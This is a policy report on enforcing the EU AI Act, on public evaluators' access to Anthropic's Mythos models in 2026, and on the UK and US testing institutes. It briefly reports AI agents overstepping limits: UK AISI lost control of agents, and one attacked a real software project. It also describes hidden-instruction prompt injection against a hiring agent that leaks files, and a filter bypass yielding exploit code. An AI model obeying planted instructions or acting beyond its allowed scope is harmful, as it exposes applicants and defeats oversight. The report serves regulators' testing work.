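Article 70 requires each state to give its authorities adequate money, equipment and staff. Enough staff must be "permanently available", and their knowledge must cover AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, personal data protection, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. The article sets no minimum number of staff and does not require them to be able to run a test, so an authority could plausibly comply with a dozen lawyers and one good data scientist.

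States also had to report on their authorities' money and staff by 2 August 2025, and must do so every two years. The first report was due on the deadline for naming the authorities, which most states missed, so many had little to report. The next is due in August 2027, four months before the rules on hiring tools apply. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them. A government can therefore comply without telling the public how many testers it employs or what it spends on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare states' capacity.

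Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities wide powers to inspect high-risk systems. An authority can demand the provider's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test the system, if necessary through a programming interface. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and has exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

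These rights concern only high-risk systems, and the delay of the high-risk rules also delays the definition of such systems, so the rights will have little to apply to before December 2027. Until then, national authorities have fewer rules to enforce. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 they have shared enforcement of the bans on certain AI practices and of the duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes.

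Some of those checks are easy, such as asking a chatbot whether it is human. Checking compliance with the new ban on tools that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, needs more care. To find out whether a tool's safeguards hold, a tester has to try to get past them, and a test that produced child sexual abuse material would normally be a crime. Under the Omnibus recitals, the ban should not prevent red-teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence, so a tester's legal protection depends on the criminal law of the country where the test takes place.

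Under Article 79, when a system presents a risk, the authority evaluates it against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its own market and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If anyone objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification.

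A test by one national authority can lead to a product being removed from the market in all 27 EU countries, so authorities in the other 26 need to be able to judge whether the test was sound.

### How far the member states have got

According to Marcelin, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the Commission page containing the list, marks three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. According to the same page, the Commission may open infringement proceedings against states that miss the deadline.

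In its count of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute instead checked whether each state had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves testing laboratories. Nine states had named both. Twelve had a bill, an announcement or one authority, and six had named nobody: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. This list only partly matches the Commission's, which had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, although the institute counted all four as having designated their authorities.

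Even nine may be too high a count. The institute counts Denmark as finished because a Danish law has been in force since August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor and that Danes had nowhere to complain. Perhaps the 2025 law covered only the parts of the Act that applied at the time.

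The law firm CMS gives a much larger figure in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. That figure seems to include every existing product regulator that could encounter AI in its own field, down to regional offices. CMS does not estimate how many of them could test an AI system.

The states that have chosen have chosen differently:

| State | Who checks AI systems | Position in mid-June 2026 |
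|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 15 existing regulators, with a National AI Office to coordinate them | Regulators designated in 2025; the Office was due by 2 August 2026 |
| Germany | The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy and other networks | Cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026; parliament had yet to pass it |
| Spain | AESIA, an agency created for AI supervision in 2023, with sectoral authorities | AESIA in place; the notifying authority still awaited a law |
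| Malta | The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, with the data protection commissioner | Designated |
| Portugal | The telecoms regulator | Announced; no notifying authority named |

In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) describe the choice behind this table. A new agency can hire for AI skills from the start, but it takes a long time to build and knows little about any one industry. An existing regulator knows its own industry but may neglect others. For Germany, they preferred a "competence centre" inside an existing regulator, where computer scientists and lawyers would work together on particular cases, though they expected the technical posts to be hard to fill.

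Spain took the first route. AESIA can build one team and one set of methods, and sectoral authorities supply some of the knowledge it lacks. Germany is taking the second. Novelli and colleagues judged that the Bundesnetzagentur had a broad remit but might lack AI expertise, and they rated the Federal Office for Information Security higher on technical skill. Whether the Bundesnetzagentur builds a competence centre matters more for testing than its formal position in government. The Bundesnetzagentur is also Germany's contact point, which its *Single Point of Contact* describes as the only channel through which the Commission and the other states' contact points deal with the country on AI.

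Ireland spread the work most widely, across fifteen regulators. In September 2025 the government said the country was among the few fully ready to enforce the rules (Euronews, 2025). That is certainly true of the law, but technical testing is a weaker point. The regulators can recognise a bad medical device or a misleading loan offer in their own fields, but none will see enough AI cases to keep its testing skills in practice. The National AI Office is the obvious place for a shared technical team. If it only coordinates, the regulators will have to find testers elsewhere.

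In Malta, nearly every case goes to one authority, which helps it build experience. But the same few people would have to deal with a bank's chatbot one month and hospital software the next. The authority also approves the laboratories that certify some of the products it checks, which the Act allows provided the authority stays impartial. Italy's choice is the most interesting for testing because the country gave market surveillance to its National Cybersecurity Agency, which routinely attacks software to find its faults.

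### Testing the recruitment agent alone

Suppose it is 2028 and the complaint about the leaked files reaches the Portuguese authority. The company should also have reported the leak, because the Act counts a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Before reporting the leak, the company must not change the system in ways that could obscure the cause.

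The authority can begin without telling the company. The 2019 regulation lets it acquire a sample under a cover identity, and Article 74 lets it do so remotely. An official can therefore sign up as a small employer, get the same product as any customer, and invent a vacancy and a few hundred applicants. She can't isolate the agent, because it runs on the company's servers and has web access. But she can limit the test to invented people, with email addresses and web pages that the authority controls, and watch where the messages go. For riskier tests she will need an isolated copy from the company, and she will have to give up her cover to get it.

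Her first test repeats the attack. She hides instructions, in Portuguese and in English, as white text in CVs, in the files' properties, and on a web page that the agent will look up. She runs each version many times to get a success rate for each kind of attack.

Next she checks whether the part the company built caused the leak. The agent could read documents from strangers, open other applicants' files and send email in the same session. She asks for a version that can't open other people's files while it reads a CV. If the leak stops, the authority has found a fix the company can make itself, however easy the model is to trick.

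That result matters a great deal in law. Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts to manipulate it through its inputs. The system's provider has this duty even if it rents the model from someone else. Portugal could therefore order the company to fix the agent without knowing who was at fault for the original weakness.

While testing the agent, the authority can also check for discrimination without knowing anything about the model. The European Commission notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, and that this makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring. A paired test avoids this problem by comparing outcomes. The tester submits each CV twice, once with a Portuguese surname and once with a Ukrainian one, and counts the pairs in which only one CV gets an interview.

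Suppose she runs 400 pairs and the agent treats both CVs alike in 340. In the other 60 it invites one and rejects the other, choosing the Portuguese name 40 times and the other name 20 times. If the agent had no preference, she would expect about 30 each. The usual statistic is the difference divided by the square root of the sum, here (40 − 20)/√60 ≈ 2.6 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about once in a hundred tests. The agent's inconsistency adds to the 60 mismatched pairs but doesn't favour either name, so the method works even when the agent gives two answers to the same CV.

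A Portuguese equality body could request this test. Under Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system if the documents don't settle whether someone has broken the law. The market surveillance authority must then do so within a reasonable time, even if it has no laboratory of its own. All 27 states have named their rights authorities, and Portugal has 14.

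### Where Portugal needs facts about the model

The authority still has reasons to investigate the underlying model and its developer. The company may propose a cheaper fix, such as a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to ignore commands in CVs, and the authority would need to know how reliably the model would obey it. A fair fine depends on whether the developer had warned its customers about the weakness. Other companies' products may have the same weakness, and an order against one Lisbon firm would not fix them.

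The authority can find out some of this by itself. It can rent the same model from the developer, like any other customer, and try the planted instructions without the company's software. It can also ask the company to run the agent on a different model. If the attack then stops working, the first model is a more likely cause. This evidence is weak, though, because developers tune an agent's instructions to one model, so the swap changes both the model and how well the instructions suit it.

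Only the developer knows certain other facts, including the exact version of the model that ran on the day of the leak, whether the model has been changed since, and what the developer's own tests had found. The rule against altering a system after an incident binds the Lisbon company but not the American developer, so by the time Portugal repeats the attack, it may be testing a repaired model.

The authority can seek those facts through Article 75, but it first has to make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. It would ask the Lisbon company for documentation on the model's abilities and limits. The company should have this, since Article 53 requires developers to supply it to companies that build on their models. The authority would then write to the developer, and keep the letters. Only then can it send the AI Office a reasoned request explaining why it can't conclude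 its investigation without the information. The request starts the 30-day limit.

The condition that the authority must be unable to conclude its investigation is awkward, because if Portugal can already show that the agent fails Article 15, a strict reader in Brussels could answer that it doesn't need the model's details. The authority would do better to ask while it is still unclear which fix is cheaper, and to ask specifically for the version history for certain dates, the developer's results on planted instructions, and the warnings the developer gave to customers. A request for "information on the model's security" may bring back only marketing material. The authority needs someone who knows what a developer's test results look like to make a specific request.

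Thirty days is a short deadline if the AI Office has to get the answer from the developer first. In December 2026 it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could meet the deadline by sending the information it already has, but that may include nothing on planted instructions. In the meantime, Portugal can protect the public by restricting the agent within its borders. But if another state objects and the case goes through every stage, the Commission's decision could come some eight months after the request to the AI Office, and the developer may have retired the model by then.

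Confidentiality can do as much damage as delay. Article 78 obliges every authority to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure, and delete it when it is no longer needed. The AI Office would be sending a list of attacks that work against a model used across Europe to an agency whose computers it has never inspected, so it might prefer to send a summary. That may be enough for an investigator but is less useful in court, where the Lisbon company has the right to be heard and will want to see the evidence against it, which belongs to its American supplier. The law has no rule for resolving this conflict. The new Article 75d lets the AI Office set terms for disclosing such material to the accused company when the Office is itself the enforcer, but the article does not extend this to national cases.

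The duty to delete also makes it harder for an authority to learn. Evaluators improve by comparing a new model with earlier ones, and an authority that deletes its files after each case has to start again.

### Shared means

Article 84 seems written for authorities that can't test for themselves. The Commission must designate at least one Union AI testing support structure to test systems when national authorities ask, develop new methods and give independent technical advice. The structure could run all the Lisbon tests in a proper closed environment. It would have no power of its own to open the American developer's model, so the questions for the AI Office would remain.

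The article gives no deadline. The Commission's page on the national authorities describes their cooperation and the tools they can use, but doesn't mention a testing structure. If none is operating by the end of 2027, authorities will begin checking high-risk systems with whatever national resources they have, plus the Scientific Panel experts they can call on for a fee.

Under Article 74, several authorities, with or without the Commission, can also jointly investigate a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in two or more member states. The AI Office helps coordinate these investigations. If the Lisbon company also sells in Spain, AESIA could run the agent tests while the Portuguese authority visits the company's office. The article's wording suits a sweep of hiring tools across several countries better than a quick response to one complaint.

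The Omnibus also lets the AI Office appoint experts and investigative teams from national authorities, if those authorities agree, when it supervises the systems it took over in August 2026. The Office must share their findings with the national authorities concerned. A Portuguese official who spent three months testing a large developer's chatbot with the Office, for example, would come home knowing how to do such tests.

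For routine cooperation, the authorities meet in a standing group under the AI Board. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), reports that the Board's meeting of 17 September 2026 had market surveillance cooperation and recent AI incidents on its agenda. Countries already share inspection records and warnings about dangerous products through EU databases, and a new database will register high-risk AI systems. A record that an agent failed in Lisbon is useful to an inspector in Tallinn, and it would be more useful with the test files attached, so that she could rerun them in Estonian. But sharing the files is risky because developers and criminals would want them too.

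Authorities may get practice sooner through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies try out AI before selling it. Every member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, though several states may share one, and the Commission may supply technical support and tools. An authority would then have a few months to watch companies test their systems before it has to test systems without their help. Lithuania has already started pilots.

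### Can a national authority judge an advanced model?

Sceptics are right that national authorities can't test the model itself. A telecoms regulator in a country of ten million people will not find out whether a frontier model could help build a weapon, and the AI Act doesn't ask it to. The sceptics have a better argument that products are becoming harder to tell apart from the models inside them. When a company adds only a page of instructions and access to a mailbox to another company's model, testing the product mostly means testing the model, which takes the same skills. Even with far more staff than Portugal will have, UK AISI lost control of agents in a test.

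The argument for national testing is that most people encounter AI harm when a system is used, for example through a rejected application or a leaked file, and that evaluators in Brussels would be poor judges of it. The paired test is the best evidence for this view. It required no access to the model, cyber range or secret information, but it needed somebody who knew which surnames Portuguese employers discriminate against. Banking supervisors are a second example. Novelli and colleagues point out that these supervisors have tested and supervised banks' machine-learning models since at least the 2008 financial crisis.

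Both sides are guessing how common each kind of harm is. If most harms resemble biased ranking, each country needs statisticians and people who know its labour market. If most resemble the hijacked agent, each country needs a few people who have run agent tests, wherever they learned, and a quick answer from the AI Office. Nobody can yet count the cases, because the duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, and hiring tools don't legally become high-risk until December 2027.

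## Who was allowed to test Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that European authorities badly wanted to test. The Commission could not demand access to any model for another four months. Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, so everyone, including governments, had to ask to use it.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos for security reasons. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system that many firewalls run on, let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted the owners of important software to repair such flaws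 before criminals had an equally capable tool. Through Project Glasswing, it shared the model with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A wider release had to wait for filters that could block dangerous uses. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company knew of no developer that had built such filters by June.

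These are good reasons against general release, but weaker reasons for excluding a public evaluator that could prevent unauthorized use of its account, because the evaluator would run the model in a closed environment.

### What each public body obtained

| Public body | April and May 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Early access to Mythos Preview; published results in both months | Was running Mythos 5 by 28 July |
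| Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Talks with Anthropic, no test | No access reported |
| European AI Office | Dialogue with Anthropic, no access | No access reported |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Offer of access at the end of May | Access to Mythos 5, confirmed on 10 September |

AISI published its first results on 13 April, six days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI had run the same cyber tests on models since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

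The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find and exploit one weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

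AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-protected network, because the range had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers along the way.

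*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

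Authorities in the European Union had much less information about the model. In April Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI's head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given her staff some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company.

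The AI Office was already talking to Anthropic about the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the company had signed. On 6 May the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee that discussions with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). She also mentioned the Office's "analysis of the model", which had found significant abilities. Without access, that analysis must have relied on tests by others, presumably Anthropic and AISI.

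Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. The Decoder notes that under EU guidelines, a company's internal use of a model can count as a release if that use is essential to a service it offers in the Union. Either way, the Commission could not yet enforce the rules.

OpenAI was more forthcoming. In the week of 11 May George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the company's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had also begun to contact member states. According to LaCasse's headline, OpenAI granted access, but the article describes an offer and continuing talks, so it is unclear when any European official first used the model. By 10 September ENISA had OpenAI's latest models,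 including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had a commercial reason to offer access while its rival kept the EU waiting. Osborne said the purpose was to make sure that Europe's institutions and utilities were "properly defended", which is different from judging whether OpenAI's model is safe.

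### Why ENISA waited until September

Anthropic itself chose who could test Claude Mythos for the first eight weeks. It picked mostly American partners that own or maintain important software, and it was discussing the model with American officials at the time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and the Commission held four or five meetings without a breakthrough. At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for access in person, a trip that Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) had reported in advance. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency with access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

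Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU then had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards before ENISA could start using the model. A source close to the talks described the same task to Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Anthropic set security requirements for all the roughly 150 organisations it invited to join Glasswing on 2 June. The caution makes sense, because anyone who stole a Mythos account could use it for hacking, and a list of the flaws it has found is nearly as dangerous until somebody repairs them. Neither side has said which safeguards ENISA lacked.

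The American government intervened before they had agreed terms. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger filters. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

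The order stemmed from a disputed test result. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of them found the same flaws and all eight tested on the exploit reproduced it. This evidence suggests that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, tested the old and new filters and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. European officials had lost access because of this dispute and had no way to check who was right.

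The order matters to other foreign evaluators because of how it defined an export. ENISA would have used Mythos over the internet, with the model staying on servers that Anthropic controls. The Commerce Department had long held that remote use of software is not an export, and it published three opinions saying so between 2009 and 2014. The June letter treated remote access to the model as an export that needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order's worldwide scope unprecedented and notes that one of Anthropic's customers had already sued to overturn it. If the new reading stands, Washington can cut off any foreign tester's access to an American model overnight.

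Brussels therefore had to negotiate with both Anthropic and Washington. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the Commission took the matter to the White House. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and the company restored it to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over access for its other partners, including international ones. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer to ENISA had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

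Ten more weeks passed. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), a wire report, says the two sides spent the months before September negotiating how far ENISA could use the model. Techzine adds that the final terms limit ENISA to defensive use. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* concludes that nobody has explained why access took another two months after the export ban ended. The ban was in force for only 18 of the 101 days between the news of the offer and the Commission's confirmation, so the ban alone can't explain most of the wait. Washington's informal say over international partners and the work on safeguards may have lasted longer, but no official has said how much time each took.

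When ENISA gained access, it was testing a model that Anthropic had already replaced. Nieuws.nl reported in September that ENISA did not yet have the newer Mythos 5.1. On 6 October Anthropic announced that existing Glasswing members would move to a new access tier that includes 5.1, so ENISA may have it by now, though neither ENISA nor Anthropic has confirmed this.

### Whether the AI Act played a part

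In May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos "if needed". ENISA, not the AI Office, got access 39 days after those powers took effect, and the public record doesn't show that the powers led to it. In September, Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and mentioned no legal power. As of December, the Commission had still not announced an evaluation under Article 92.

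The new power may still have helped, because Anthropic knew that the Commission would soon be able to demand access and may have preferred to settle terms voluntarily. The Commission's legal position had also improved over the summer. Whatever the status of Mythos Preview, Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5 and was back on sale worldwide from 1 July, so from August the AI Office could plausibly have asked to test that model without its filters. Nobody has reported that it did.

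No case has yet shown what would happen if a demand under Article 92 of the EU AI Act conflicted with an American export order. In June, Anthropic would have had to break American law to give a Commission official access to Mythos 5, and in August it would have risked a European fine for refusing. The Commission could respond by taking the model off the European market, but it would still not have tested the model.

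### What got a tester in

The Decoder attributes the EU's exclusion to the lack of a European body that could match Anthropic's technical expertise. AISI had tested at least 16 models by April, three of them before their public launch, and Anthropic had reason to want its assessment. In June the company also had AISI and the US government attack Fable 5's filters before launch.

Technical skill was not enough to get access, since the BSI, one of Europe's stronger technical agencies, got only conversations. It wasn't always necessary either, since the first Glasswing partners got access because they own software that much of the world depends on. AISI may also have had an advantage because it cannot fine anybody. A developer that lets AISI in gets a technical report, while one that lets the AI Office in may be giving it evidence to use against the developer. Any developer's lawyers would consider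 that risk, though there is no sign that Anthropic reasoned this way.

A tester's standing with the American government also seems to have mattered. The June order covered British officials as much as Greek or German ones, yet AISI was running Mythos 5 by 28 July, at least six weeks before ENISA's access became public. AISI's containment was imperfect, since it discovered the same day that one of its agents had attacked a real software project. In the EU, only the Commission could have raised access with both Anthropic and the White House. A telecoms regulator in Lisbon would have struggled to get a meeting with either, which is a strong reason to negotiate access once, in Brussels, for the whole EU.

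But the Commission's success left the EU's access, legal power and expertise in separate bodies. ENISA has the model, but it works on cyber defence, and its access terms reportedly allow only defensive use. Those terms may or may not permit attacks on simulated networks, which were AISI's most informative tests. The AI Office has the legal power but no reported access. The BSI has experienced security staff, but Anthropic has not reported giving it the model. The Free Press Journal lists France and Germany among the countries whose organisations joined Glasswing in June, but Anthropic did not name those organisations. ENISA has announced no results from its tests, and it is not publicly known whether it may share its findings with the AI Office or national authorities.

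### Models that need no permission

European testers did not face these obstacles with Chinese models. In October, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, confirmed to Politico that they were testing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. ENISA was testing "a couple" of them. The JRC had not asked the developers for special access or licences, and it ran the models on its own secure computers (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). Its study examines the abilities, weaknesses and risks of these models and of leading American and European systems.

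A tester that has a model's weights can do almost everything that the EU had to ask for in the Mythos case. It can remove the model's safeguards, train it further and examine its inner workings. It can also rerun a test a year later on the same version, because the developer can't alter or retire the tester's copy. Once the files are on the tester's own servers, no foreign government can cut off access to them. The tester still needs those servers, and it has no developer to ask for internal test results.

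It also needs people who can run hard tests, and free access does not supply them. A second Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's work. Stanciuc reports no results from either body. Access to the models has not yet produced anything like the report that AISI published six days after Mythos Preview appeared.

ENISA and the JRC are building some of the missing equipment. Their joint testing platform, due by the end of 2026, will let energy companies, banks and hospitals try AI tools on mock networks. A mock network is most of what a cyber range needs, so the two bodies could later use the platform to evaluate models if they staff it for that. The platform is part of the Commission's July action plan on AI and cybersecurity, which otherwise consists mostly of recommendations and relies on negotiated access to American models, according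 to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

Negotiated access may matter less for the next model as dangerous as Mythos. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of that class within six to twelve months, and that some could release them without safeguards against misuse. If a company publishes the weights of such a model, the JRC could start testing it that day, but any criminal group with enough computing power could also run it.

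## Evaluation institutes without enforcement powers in Britain and the United States

UK AISI, a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employs some of the most experienced public evaluators of frontier models, but it cannot issue fines and tests unreleased models only when developers agree. Federal testers in the United States also work by agreement, while the laws that bind American developers come from the states. Both countries therefore separate evaluation from enforcement, whereas the EU's AI Act assigns the two functions to the AI Office.

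### Britain's institute

AISI started in 2023 with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer. By August 2025 AISI employed around 250 people, about 90 of them in technical posts. A year later the AI Office's whole safety unit had about 40 people. AISI's American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI.

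AISI hired faster than the AI Office partly because it can pay more than ordinary civil service jobs do, but also because it can take people of nearly any nationality. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders had also freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy to work like "great startups within government". Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, later advised the then prime minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI draws strong technical staff even though private employers pay more.

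Developers let AISI test their models before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. Shared software makes it easier to compare results. In May 2026, UK AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and work together on good practice in evaluation.

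AISI's findings can affect policy quickly. On 13 April 2026 it published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview. Two days later the technology secretary and the security minister published *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), which warned companies that AI models were becoming able to find and exploit software weaknesses, work that used to need rare skills. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links the warning to AISI's finding that Mythos was far better at cyber attacks than any model it had previously tested. The letter urged businesses to protect themselves but placed no duty on Anthropic.

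British regulators apply their own sectors' laws to AI, and AISI has no formal role in their cases. Suppose the Lisbon company sold its recruitment agent in Manchester, and the agent leaked applicants' files. The data protection regulator would investigate the company. AISI might already know how often the underlying model follows planted instructions, but no British law obliges it to share that result, whereas Article 75 of the AI Act obliges the AI Office to answer Portugal within 30 days. AISI's agreement with the developer might even forbid it from disclosing the result.

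Ministers are better placed than regulators to combine supervisory and technical knowledge. Breeden and Woods addressed *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*, a letter from the Bank of England and its supervisory arm on AI in financial services, to the Treasury, the business department and the ministry that houses AISI. That ministry can compare a bank supervisor's concerns with AISI's test results, but a supervisor who needs a technical answer for a particular case still has to ask for it as a favour.

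### The directors' letter

AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the institute published their message the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs, and Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces the exchange. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

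In the passages that Burnham and the press quoted, the directors did not ask for more staff or legal powers. The government provided more money but did not change AISI's powers. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Budget provided another £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not specify AISI's share. Burnham offered AISI's help to other countries and to developers that want an independent evaluation, and the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. The only bill in the announcement concerns the cyber security of essential services, data centres and IT providers.

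Burnham also wants independent experts to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs, asked whether the companies would accept that, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

In September Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. MPs have fewer grounds for holding AISI to account than they would with a regulator, which has statutory duties and makes decisions that companies can appeal.

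### Seventeen days without new models

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". If so, the policy had hardly limited AISI's access in April, when it tested Mythos Preview early.

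Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI and was offering it only to some American organisations. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access to Mythos 5.1 after 17 days. They count from Politico's report on 24 September to a Telegraph report on 11 October, so AISI had probably been without the model for longer. They conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. Only legislation could give it a right to access the models.

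It is hard to say how much a legal right would have helped. The White House made a request, and a binding duty in Britain would have given a company good reason to refuse it. But if Washington had issued an order, as it did in June, a British law would have put Anthropic in the same bind as a demand from the AI Office. Anthropic could also have kept the model off the British market, and then nobody in Britain could have tested it.

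### The American federal testers

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes as expanding its work with the leading American developers.

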